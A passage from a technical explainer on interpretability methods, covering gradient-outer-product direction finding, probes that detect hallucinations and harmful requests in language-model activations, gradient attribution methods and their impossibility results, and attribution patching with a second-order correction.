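Some form of the last condition is necessary because the square of a single ±1 input is constant. If a direction u spreads over many inputs, (u·x)² contains products of different inputs and therefore varies. Zhu and colleagues measure the spread by *coherence*, which for a single direction is d times its largest squared entry. The theorem requires coherence to grow more slowly than d^(1/2+δ/4). The coordinate directions of the running example have coherence proportional to d, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

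It does cover the same link, z₁ + z₂² + z₃z₄z₅, when each of the five directions spreads over many inputs. The part of degree one varies only along the first direction, the part up to degree two varies along the first two, and the part up to degree three varies along all five. So p must be 3, and the theorem requires more than d³ samples, which is more than a million when d = 100. If the labels have no noise, training on the squared response lowers p to 2, because the average Hessian of f² is non-zero along all five directions.

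Zhu and colleagues tested two links with 100 inputs. One was a line plus a Hermite polynomial of degree four in the same projection, with equal variances. The line makes p = 1 sufficient, so slightly more than d samples should reveal the direction, while predicting the whole response with a fixed kernel takes about d⁴, or 100 million. The other link was

h(z) = z₁z₂ + (z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1)/2,

for which p = 2. As they added samples, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces became small while the first fit's test error was still relatively large. Further rounds of the RFM reduced both substantially. The theorem covers only the first fit and the reweighting that follows it, and the improvement in later predictions remains a conjecture. They also tried directions that each involved only about four inputs, which violates the coherence condition, and concluded that recovery works more broadly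 than the theorem guarantees.

Simpler methods would also find these directions. Regression works for the first link because its average slope is non-zero, and the second link has a non-zero average Hessian that can be used instead. For normal inputs, the best methods need only about d samples for the second link, while the theorem requires more than d². The kernel's AGOP still has an advantage, because it collects every degree up to p in one matrix, so a researcher doesn't have to know in advance whether the response is odd, even or mixed.

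### Detecting concepts in language models

In *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues applied RFMs to the activations of language models. For each labelled text, they recorded the last token's activation at every layer, and trained one RFM per layer to predict the label. They used the leading eigenvectors of each RFM's AGOP as that layer's concept directions. *Science* published a later version in 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*; the numbers here are from the 2025 version.

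They differentiated the trained predictor, not the language model, so the eigenvectors show which directions carry information about the label, as a linear probe does, rather than which directions the language model's output depends on.

Four of the seven detection tasks concern hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up. Two of these come from HaluEval, one from FAVA, and one from HaluEval-Wild, which sorts questions likely to cause hallucinations into six types. The other three tasks test for harmful requests (AgentHarm), toxic messages (ToxicChat) and untruthful answers (TruthGen). The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, using the best single layer for each method. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

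| Task | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression | Paired differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.808 |
| HaluEval, general | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.244 | 0.629 |
| FAVA | 0.614 | 0.603 | 0.235 | 0.320 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.658 | not applicable |
| AgentHarm | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 | 0.667 |
| ToxicChat | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 | 0.160 |
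| TruthGen | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.850 |

The main detection results don't include the difference of class means. The closest method, shown in the last column, takes the leading principal component of the differences between paired examples. It did worse than the RFM on all six tasks where it applies.

The RFM had mixed results against linear probes. It scored highest on four tasks, and a linear method scored highest on three. Its lead over linear regression on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild was smaller than the standard deviation between test splits. The evidence for the RFM is clearer on the general HaluEval task, for which Beaglehole and colleagues reused directions learned from questions and answers. Its accuracy there was 82.0%, compared with 78.6% for linear regression, with standard deviations below half a percentage point. On ToxicChat, linear regression beat the RFM in all three models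 tested.

Beaglehole and colleagues also combined layers by training a final predictor on the projections from all of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better of the two versions with an RFM at each layer beat the version that used linear regression both at each layer and for the final predictor. It did so on every task, by 0.006 to 0.035. On Llama-3.3-70B, the fully linear version led by 0.003 on ToxicChat and 0.001 on TruthGen, while the RFM version led by 0.022 on AgentHarm.

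Gaps this small suggest that these concepts affect activations mostly in ways a linear probe can read. The gap would be much larger for a symmetric concept. For example, if a label is true when |x₂| > 1, logistic regression learns a slope of zero, never predicts "true", and has an F1 score of zero, while a good nonlinear predictor can approach 1. So the experiments don't test the case in which the AGOP has the greatest theoretical advantage. Even when the AGOP finds the right direction for such a concept, a linear final predictor can't use it, because the label depends on the size of the projection and not on its sign.

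High detection accuracy is also weaker evidence for a direction than it seems. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested single RFM directions in four models on 11 concepts, such as whether a prompt asks for C++ or Python code. They trained a linear classifier on the projection onto each direction. In the best layer, RFM directions averaged 98% to 99% accuracy, but random directions reached 87% to 95%. The gap was much larger when averaged over all layers, with 93% to 97% for RFM directions and 66% to 68% for random ones.

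### An eigenvector has no sign

If v is an eigenvector of M, so is −v. The functions f and −f also have the same AGOP, so the matrix can't show whether moving along v strengthens a concept or weakens it. A classifier trained on the projections can learn the sign from the labels, but anyone adding v to activations has to choose the sign.

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) compute the correlation between the projections and the labels, and flip v if the correlation is negative. This rule, which Hsu and colleagues also use, works when the concept becomes more likely in one direction. When the response is exactly symmetric, the true correlation is zero, so the sign depends on sampling noise.

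The rule is also unreliable when the response is nearly symmetric. For the response (x + 0.1)², the covariance between x and the response is 0.2. With 400 samples, the number Davarmanesh and colleagues used to train each concept, the standard error of that covariance is about 0.16, so the estimated sign is wrong about one time in ten. Even the correct sign is of little use, because moving in the positive direction from x = −1 to x = −0.5 lowers the response from 0.81 to 0.16. For such a concept, the useful quantity is the distance from the centre, and the direction that increases it depends on the starting point.

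### Ripples, steps and directions without data

The proof that the AGOP finds the central subspace concerns which eigenvalues are zero, and says nothing about whether the largest ones belong to the most important directions. Add a small, fast ripple to the running example:

f(x) + 0.1 sin(50x₆).

A sine wave has a mean square of one half, so the ripple adds 0.01/2 = 0.005 to the variance, which was 4. The ripple's slope is 5 cos(50x₆), with a mean square of 25/2 = 12.5. The AGOP therefore ranks x₆ first, with about three times the weight of x₂, although x₆ accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance. x₆ does belong in the central subspace, because f depends on it, but a researcher who keeps only the top eigenvector would discard the other 99.9% of the variance.

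The ripple's slopes cancel almost perfectly in the average gradient. Averaging gradients over a small neighbourhood of each input before taking outer products gives some of the same benefit without losing symmetric effects. Adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each input and averaging the gradient over the noise multiplies the ripple's slope by e^(−12.5), or about four millionths. The other slopes don't change, because this averaging preserves 2x₂ and products such as x₄x₅. With 100 noisy copies of each input, random error leaves an entry of about 0.125 for x₆, well below the 1 for x₁.

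A kernel predictor smooths in a similar way. With realistic amounts of data, it learns mainly the low-degree parts of a function, and the ripple's average degree is 12.5/0.005 = 2,500. The kernel's AGOP would therefore miss x₆ completely, which is good here but would not be for a response that depends on fine detail.

Steps cause the opposite failure. Let f be 1 when x₁ > 0 and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so M is zero. Regression from labelled data can still detect that f depends on x₁, because their covariance is about 0.4. Language models contain steps wherever they make a hard choice, such as picking the highest-scoring token or, in some designs, sending a token to one of several subnetworks. Differentiating the scores instead of the final choice avoids the step from picking a token.

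A very steep slope is hardly better than a jump. If we replace the step with the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−1000x₁)), the AGOP's entry for x₁ is about 66, but almost all of it comes from inputs within 0.01 of zero. Fewer than 1% of inputs lie there, so a sample of 100 has a 45% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the estimate is close to zero. Otherwise, the estimate can be in the hundreds or thousands.

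A network's gradient can also point in directions along which the data never vary. If x₆ is zero in every input, f(x) and f(x) + 100x₆ give identical outputs on the data, but the AGOP of the second has an entry of 10,000 for x₆. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't remove such slopes, because the update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. A weight attached to a pixel that is always black therefore keeps its random starting value unless a separate penalty shrinks it.

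One correction is to measure slopes per standard deviation of the data. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, this replaces M with Σ^½MΣ^½, which is zero along any direction in which the data don't vary. The corrected matrix also doesn't depend on units, whereas measuring an input in metres instead of millimetres multiplies its diagonal entry in M by a million. In the first round, Laplace-kernel predictors have zero slope along directions in which the data don't vary even without the correction, because each of their gradients is a weighted sum of differences between data points.

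Neither remedy helps when the data vary along a direction but take only some of the values on it. If every coordinate in the running example is +1 or −1, x₂² is always 1, so x₂ has no effect on the output for any real input. But the slope 2x₂ is still +2 or −2, so the AGOP has the same entries as before and ranks x₂ first. Changing x₂ from 1 to −1 and comparing the two outputs would show that they are the same.

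## Gradient attributions for a single input

The methods so far search for directions that matter across many inputs. Gradient attributions instead explain one output, such as why a network labelled a particular photo "fireboat". They give every input coordinate a score. For images, developers usually display these scores as a heat map over the pixels. Because these methods analyze one input at a time, opposite slopes at different inputs can't cancel. But several of them compare the input with a reference input, the *baseline*, and a poorly chosen baseline brings the cancellation back.

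### Four ways to score an input

*Saliency* is the size of the slope at the input, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied it to image networks in 2013. It shows which pixels would change the output most if we altered them slightly.

*Gradient times input* multiplies the signed slope by the coordinate's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the multiplication with two investments that grow to a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The second has the larger slope, so the next dollar would add more to the total if invested there. Multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives each investment's contribution to the total, which is $105,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second.

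Daniel Smilkov and colleagues proposed *SmoothGrad* in 2017. It averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is how the previous section removed the fast ripple. If the noise is normally distributed, Stein's lemma implies that this average is also the slope of the plane that best fits the network's outputs at the noisy copies.

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies each average slope by the change in that coordinate:

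IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with responses that level off. In its example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so saliency and gradient times input both give x a score of zero, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. Integrated gradients uses the average slope between a baseline of 0 and x = 2, which is 1/2. Multiplying that by the change in x gives a score of 1. Approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

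### Scores that add up

The scores from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between the baseline x′ and the input x. This property is called *completeness*. It holds because, by the chain rule, the sum of the terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes along the straight line from x′ to x, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

Many methods satisfy completeness, so Sundararajan and colleagues add further axioms. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. A coordinate that the function ignores should get zero. The scores for a weighted sum of two functions should be the same weighted sum of their scores. An earlier theorem from economics, about dividing a project's cost among its users, shows that the methods satisfying all these axioms average the gradient along some path from the baseline to the input.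 The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable coordinates equally.

Averaging over several paths can also treat the input coordinates equally. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and underlie the popular method SHAP, are computed by switching the coordinates from baseline to input one at a time and averaging each one's effect over every possible order. If a function returns the smaller of two numbers, and the input is (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

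### The running example at one input

The example input is (1, 2, 1, 1, 1) on the five relevant coordinates and zero on the other five. The output is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, compared with 0 at the all-zero baseline. The gradient at the input is (1, 4, 1, 1, 1) on the relevant coordinates, and every method in the table assigns zero to the other five.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃, x₄, x₅ (each) | Sum | Change in output |
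|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the zero baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Saliency or SmoothGrad at the input | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 4 | 1/3 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from the mirror image | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 4 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over normal baselines | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 5 | 5 |

At zero, the square has zero slope and the triple product's derivatives are all zero, so the gradient is nonzero only for x₁. SmoothGrad wouldn't help, because it averages gradients at nearby points, and the square's slopes on either side of zero cancel.

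Gradient times input adds up to 12 because it counts each term as many times as its degree: 1 × 1 for the linear term, 2 × 4 for the square and 3 × 1 for the triple product. The eigenvalues of the AGOP had the same bias towards terms of high degree. The bias disappears in a network that has no constant offsets and uses only ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so gradient times input is complete.

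On the line from zero to the input, the slopes are 1 for x₁, 4α for x₂ and α² for each factor of the product. Their averages are 1, 2 and 1/3. Multiplying each average by its coordinate gives attributions of 1, 4 and 1/3. These correctly divide the output among its three terms and split the product's share equally among its factors.

Suppose the baseline is instead the negative of the input, (−1, −2, −1, −1, −1). The output there is −1 + 4 − 1 = 2, so the change to explain is 4. The slope for x₂ runs from −4 to +4 along the line and averages to zero. The scores are still complete, but x₂ gets a score of zero, even though it produces 4 of the 6 units of output at the input.

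### Baselines and contrastive pairs

Shapley values with the mirror image −x as the baseline also give x₂ a score of zero. Any complete method that scores each term separately must do the same, because x₂² equals 4 at both x and −x. The zero correctly indicates that x₂ contributes nothing to the difference between the two outputs, but it doesn't show whether the output depends on x₂.

This matters for researchers who study language models through contrastive pairs, such as a true statement and its negation. If they use one member of a pair as the baseline for the other, the two activations may lie on opposite sides of the centre. In the earlier introspection experiment, adding the difference between two concepts sometimes triggered detection in both directions. If detection were equally strong at both ends, the attributions from one end to the other would sum to zero. Measuring the response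 at the midpoint would reveal the effect, because the response there is different.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image or a text whose token vectors are all zero. But with a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black object gets zero attribution even if the network relies on it heavily.

Another option is to average over many baselines from the training data. For standard normal baselines, the score of x₂ becomes x₂² − 1, because the average of x₂² is 1. The score is 3 at x₂ = 2, zero at x₂ = 1 and −1 at x₂ = 0. The symmetric direction therefore gets a nonzero score at almost every input, but its scores average to zero over the data. A summary over many inputs has to average the absolute values of the scores instead.

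### Attributions inside a network

The coordinates of an activation, unlike the pixels of an image, are often arbitrary. We can rotate them and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the function the network computes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses this fact to argue for integrated gradients. If we rotate the axes until one of them runs from the baseline to the activation, the two differ only along that axis, so it should get all the attribution. Integrated gradients is the only method satisfying the usual axioms that guarantees this.

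Because of the same property, integrated gradients can't find directions from a single input. It can only divide the score among axes that someone has already chosen. In the running example, an axis parallel to the input gets the full score of 6, and every direction perpendicular to it gets zero. If we set x₆ to 10, the parallel axis points mostly along x₆ and still gets the full 6, even though f doesn't depend on x₆.

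Apollo's researchers wanted to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact, to find groups of features that work together. They combined the scores from many inputs by taking the root mean square, because positive and negative scores cancelled in their other attempts. They also favour the method because it takes less computation. With d features in each layer, it takes about d backward passes to score every pair, while removing features pair by pair takes about d² forward passes.

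Some critics see no reason to care about slopes near the baseline, or to require that scores add up to a fixed total. Defenders reply that without a fixed total, scores have no natural scale. The objection has some force for the triple product, where removing any one factor removes the whole effect, so a share of one third understates how much each factor matters. The choice of baseline inside a network is also unsettled. The mean activation of one layer generally doesn't produce the mean activation of the next, so scores that use each layer's mean as the baseline aren't consistent across layers.

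### Why one number per coordinate is not enough

Ancona and colleagues turned this problem into a test called *Sensitivity-n*. A method passes if, for every set of n coordinates, the scores of those coordinates add up to the drop in output when we set them all to zero. If n is the total number of coordinates, this is completeness with a zero baseline.

When all three factors of the triple product are 1, setting any one, two or three of them to zero lowers the output by 1. The factors must have equal scores by symmetry, so for the removed factors' scores to add up to that drop, each score would have to be 1 when we remove one factor, 1/2 when we remove two and 1/3 when we remove all three. Integrated gradients gives 1/3, which is right only when we remove all three. *Occlusion*, which removes one coordinate at a time and records the drop, gives 1, which is right only when we remove a single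 factor. Occlusion's scores for the whole running example add up to 8 instead of 6.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they compared, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the network behaves linearly. Integrated gradients and occlusion give exact scores even for a curved function if each coordinate has its own term, as in x₁ + x₂², but they can't represent interactions between coordinates.

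How well attribution scores predict the effect of removing features depends on the network. For each input, Ancona and colleagues removed 100 random sets of features and correlated the drop in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. Occlusion was best for single features but became worse as the sets grew, while integrated gradients captured the joint effect of many features better. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was nearly perfect, which suggests that each word contributed almost independently of the others. In Inception V3, a much larger image network, the gradient methods often got even the sign of an effect wrong.

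One response is to score pairs. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, observed that an integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input, so the method can be applied to its own scores. Their *integrated Hessians* measure how much coordinate j contributes to the score of coordinate i. For two different coordinates the formula is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

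Each coordinate also has a score with itself, equal to its ordinary score minus its scores with all the others. All the entries in the table therefore add up to the change in output.

Their main illustration is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on and 0 otherwise, and can be written as a + b − 2ab. With both inputs off as the baseline, integrated gradients gives each input zero when both are on, just as it does when both are off. When both are on, integrated Hessians gives each input 1/2 for its own effect and −1/2 for its interaction with the other. These four values still sum to zero, but they show two positive effects and an interaction that cancels them.

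ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth curve after training. They also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In "this movie was not bad", they found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", although "bad" on its own counted as negative.

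Pairs don't capture the triple product either. With all three factors at 1 and a zero baseline, all nine entries of its table are 1/9. The function

4(x₃x₄ + x₃x₅ + x₄x₅)/9 − (x₃ + x₄ + x₅)/9

has exactly the same table at that input, but contains no three-way interaction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the running example, a single score of 1 for the group x₃, x₄ and x₅ would describe the product accurately, provided that we knew which coordinates to group.

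### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) showed that a positive score does not necessarily mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero score does not necessarily mean that the feature doesn't matter, although people often read scores this way. For example, x₂ scores zero from the mirror-image baseline even though the slope at that input is 4.

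Their theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores at one input and has to decide between two ways the model might behave as one feature changes within a small interval around its value. The model might rise or fall, for example. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The method is complete, and when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, it scores each feature by its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
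- The baseline, or at least part of a baseline distribution, lies outside the interval.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. One model is f(z) = z. The other rises as 3z up to z = 1 and then falls as 4 − z. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so every complete method gives both a score of 2, even though the first model is rising near the input and the second is falling. We can give a model any score by changing it only outside a small interval around the input, which leaves the behaviour the user asks about unchanged.

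Here, "no better than random guessing" refers to a test's worst-case performance. Suppose the user tests whether the model's output falls. The test's *sensitivity* is the chance that it detects a falling output, and its *specificity* is the chance that it reports no fall when the output rises. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the worst-case values of the two, each taken over all the models in the set, add up to at most 1. A coin flip reaches that total, with 1/2 for each. So the theorem rules out a better-than-chance guarantee that covers every model in the set, but it doesn't imply that the scores mislead half the time on the networks people actually train.

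They also studied an average case. In one example, the model is az² − z, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the input is z = 1, and the baseline distribution has mean 0 and variance 0.75. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, while any complete method gives the score a/4 − 1. The signs disagree when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For changes within 10% of a feature's range, they checked whether the scores could predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Saliency-style gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every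 method was close to chance. Integrated gradients generally did worse with the mean of the data as the baseline than with the lowest value of each feature.

Integrated gradients measures the difference from a baseline, so it doesn't answer these questions about the neighbourhood of an input. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient isn't complete, and for small enough changes it predicts perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The problem also doesn't arise if the model is known to be linear. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than the input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting a 1% effect of a 5% change in one feature with five random trials. For ten features that might act together, more than 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 trials.

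### Image tests with known answers

A heat map is hard to evaluate when nobody knows which pixels matter. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built 64 × 64 images from noise and two shapes, a T and an L, so they knew which pixels determined the class. They trained networks on one linear and three non-linear tasks. The table gives the range of test accuracies across networks and backgrounds.

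| Task | What determines the class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A bright T at the top left or a bright L at the bottom right | 86–100% |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but each scales the noise beneath it | 86–100% |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L at any position, in any of four rotations | 89–100% |
| XOR | Both shapes appear, either with the same sign or with opposite signs | 99.9–100% |

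The XOR task is a version of the symmetric product z₁z₂, so both classes have the same mean image and a linear classifier does no better than chance. No single pixel carries information about the class. But at a single image, the product has a nonzero gradient with respect to each factor, so single-input methods should find both shapes. Clark and colleagues used a zero baseline for integrated gradients. If they had used each image's mirror image as the baseline, the scores for an ideal product would all have been zero.

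They scored sixteen methods, including saliency, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, on how much importance each assigned to the shapes and how far from the shapes the remaining importance lay. Scores varied more on the non-linear tasks than on the linear one, and no method was best in every case. Most methods did better with shapes in fixed positions than with shapes whose positions varied. On XOR, two methods that estimate which patterns in the data drive each neuron did best, probably because both shapes are present in every image. Non-linearity therefore made the explanations less reliable, but XOR, where the response is symmetric, was not the hardest task.

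Smooth background noise lowered most scores. With that background, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network beat nearly all the methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks. It could find the shapes because their edges are sharper than the noise, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't prove that a method explains the network.

A low score can also be misleading. Clark and colleagues count importance on background pixels as an error, but a network can use nearby background to estimate and subtract the noise on a shape. Statisticians call such inputs *suppressor variables*. They carry no information about the class by themselves, but changing them changes the output. Highlighting them is therefore a mistake if a method is meant to find inputs that are informative by themselves, but not if it is meant to find inputs the output depends on.

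Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to remove suppressors from explanations. In their toy example, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class is the sign of s₁s₂. A good classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose slope along x₃ is usually not zero. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model near the input and multiplies its slopes by the covariance of nearby training data. This covariance is the factor Σ by which class means differed from regression slopes in an earlier section, and multiplying by it brings the score of x₃ to zero. The cancellation requires a wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow one, the weighted data spread almost equally in all directions, so the covariance no longer changes the ratios between the slopes.

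PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving-shape images in XAI-TRIS, though edge detectors matched or beat it when the moving shapes were on smooth noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods' settings using the known answers, which a user wouldn't have, and several of the competing methods had no settings to tune.

The ranking changed on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. Integrated gradients placed 89% of its importance outside the lesions, compared with 93% for saliency and 97% for PatternLocal. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal's map came closest to the lesions.

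## Attribution patching and its second-order correction

Researchers often study what an internal part of a network does by changing it and running the network again. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two prompts, then rerun it on the first with one activation replaced by its value from the second. The change in the output is that activation's effect. For example, the first prompt might ask which country Barcelona is in, and the second might ask the same about Beijing. If replacing one neuron's activation makes "Spain" much less likely, that neuron helps the model recall the country.

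Each replacement takes a separate run of the network. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when DeepMind's model Chinchilla 70B processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand runs per second, testing them all would take a month.

### One gradient instead of billions of runs

Let a be an activation on the first prompt, a + δ its value on the second, and M(a) a score computed from the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. Activation patching measures the change Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a). The Taylor series of this change begins

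Δ = ∇M(a)·δ + ½δᵀHδ + …,

where H is the Hessian of M at a. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, keeps only the first term, ∇M(a)·δ. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate all 2.7 billion effects.

Researchers usually use these estimates as a filter, then measure the exact effects of the components with the largest estimates. This catches overestimates but misses components whose estimates are wrongly small. Such an error can occur when the response is symmetric around a minimum, because the gradient is zero if a is at that minimum, which makes the estimate zero too.

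Estimates of opposite sign can also cancel when averaged over many pairs of prompts, so Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values. In their tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, such as patching components in groups.

### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. The first is *saturation*, which mostly affects attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between token positions. A head scores each available position by comparing that position's *key* vector with the current position's *query* vector, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When one score is far above the rest, its weight is close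 to 1, and small changes to the score hardly affect the weight.

If only one key changes, its attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score minus a constant. If patching lowers s from 6 to 0, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5. But the slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so the first-order estimate of the fall is 0.015, about 34 times too small. Recomputing the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, corrects this error. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

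The second problem is *cancellation* within a single input, where an activation's effects along different paths through the network nearly cancel. In earlier sections, the effects that cancelled were on different inputs. Suppose an activation raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the effect through later layers by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

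Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the estimates for three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have offset most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect paths. The method helped less when they averaged over many pairs of prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one pair.

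They also propose a check for components that the estimates still miss. It patches random sets of the remaining components and compares the effects of sets that include a given component with the effects of sets that don't. The check assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up. Because it runs the network instead of relying on slopes, it can also detect symmetric effects.

### Path averages and changed gradient rules

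Integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path, are a more general correction. Applied to one component between a and a + δ, they give its exact patching effect if they use enough points. But using ten points requires ten backward passes per component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that this would take about 25 days on one GPU for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on a single task.

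A version that needs less compute moves all components along their paths together, so ten points take ten passes for the whole network. Researchers use it to score the connections between components. Plain attribution patching applied to connections is called *edge attribution patching* (EAP), and the version with path averages is called EAP-IG. However, moving all components together changes what the scores mean. On the path from zero to (1, 2, 1, 1, 1) in the running example, x₃ gets a score of 1/3, but changing x₃ alone from zero has no effect because x₄ and x₅ are still zero.

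*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares these methods by how well the connections they select reproduce the model's behaviour on their own. On a subject–verb agreement task, EAP did poorly with about 250 connections, while EAP-IG and activation patching did well. EAP probably did poorly because it missed one crucial connection, from the input to the first feed-forward layer. Yet its selection overlapped more with activation patching's than EAP-IG's did, so a high overlap with the right components doesn't guarantee that a method has found the mechanism.

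Other methods change the gradient itself. RelP replaces gradients with coefficients from different propagation rules, and EAP-GP, another 2025 variant, is meant to reduce saturation. GIM removes a part of the softmax gradient that leads to underestimates. Zhang and Wang found that GIM lowered the median error across attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%. But on the five heads with the largest effects, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. GIM was designed to find circuits, meaning sets of connected components, so accuracy on single heads may not be the fairest test.

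### The second-order term

Zhang and Wang take the next term of the Taylor series as the main part of the error:

Δ − ∇M(a)·δ = ½δᵀHδ + remainder.

If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance along the path, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6. Halving δ divides this bound by eight, but divides the second-order term by only four.

For an activation with 4,096 numbers, H has almost 17 million entries, but the formula needs only the vector Hδ, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the activation moves along δ. Computing the correction takes three steps:

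1. Compute the gradient g = ∇M(a) and keep a record of the computation, so that g can itself be differentiated.
2. Differentiate the single number g·δ with respect to a. The result is Hδ, called a *Hessian-vector product*.
3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to the first-order estimate.

The procedure takes about three times as long as attribution patching. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the first-order estimate gives a *reliability score*,

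R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M(a)·δ|).

At R = 0.1 the correction is a tenth of the estimate, and when R is above 1 the correction can reverse the estimate's sign. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging those with R above 0.3 selected 40% of the components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Errors that large occurred in 36% of the flagged components and about 3% of the unflagged ones.

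Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the flagged components. On one GPT-2 task, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. But the score already contains δᵀHδ, so anyone who has computed the score can add the one-step correction without extra compute. The score is more useful for deciding which components need several steps or an exact measurement.

The multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps and applies the second-order formula at the start of each one. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/(6K³) per step, so the total over K steps is at most L‖δ‖³/(6K²). Using five steps reduces this bound by a factor of 25 compared with a single step.

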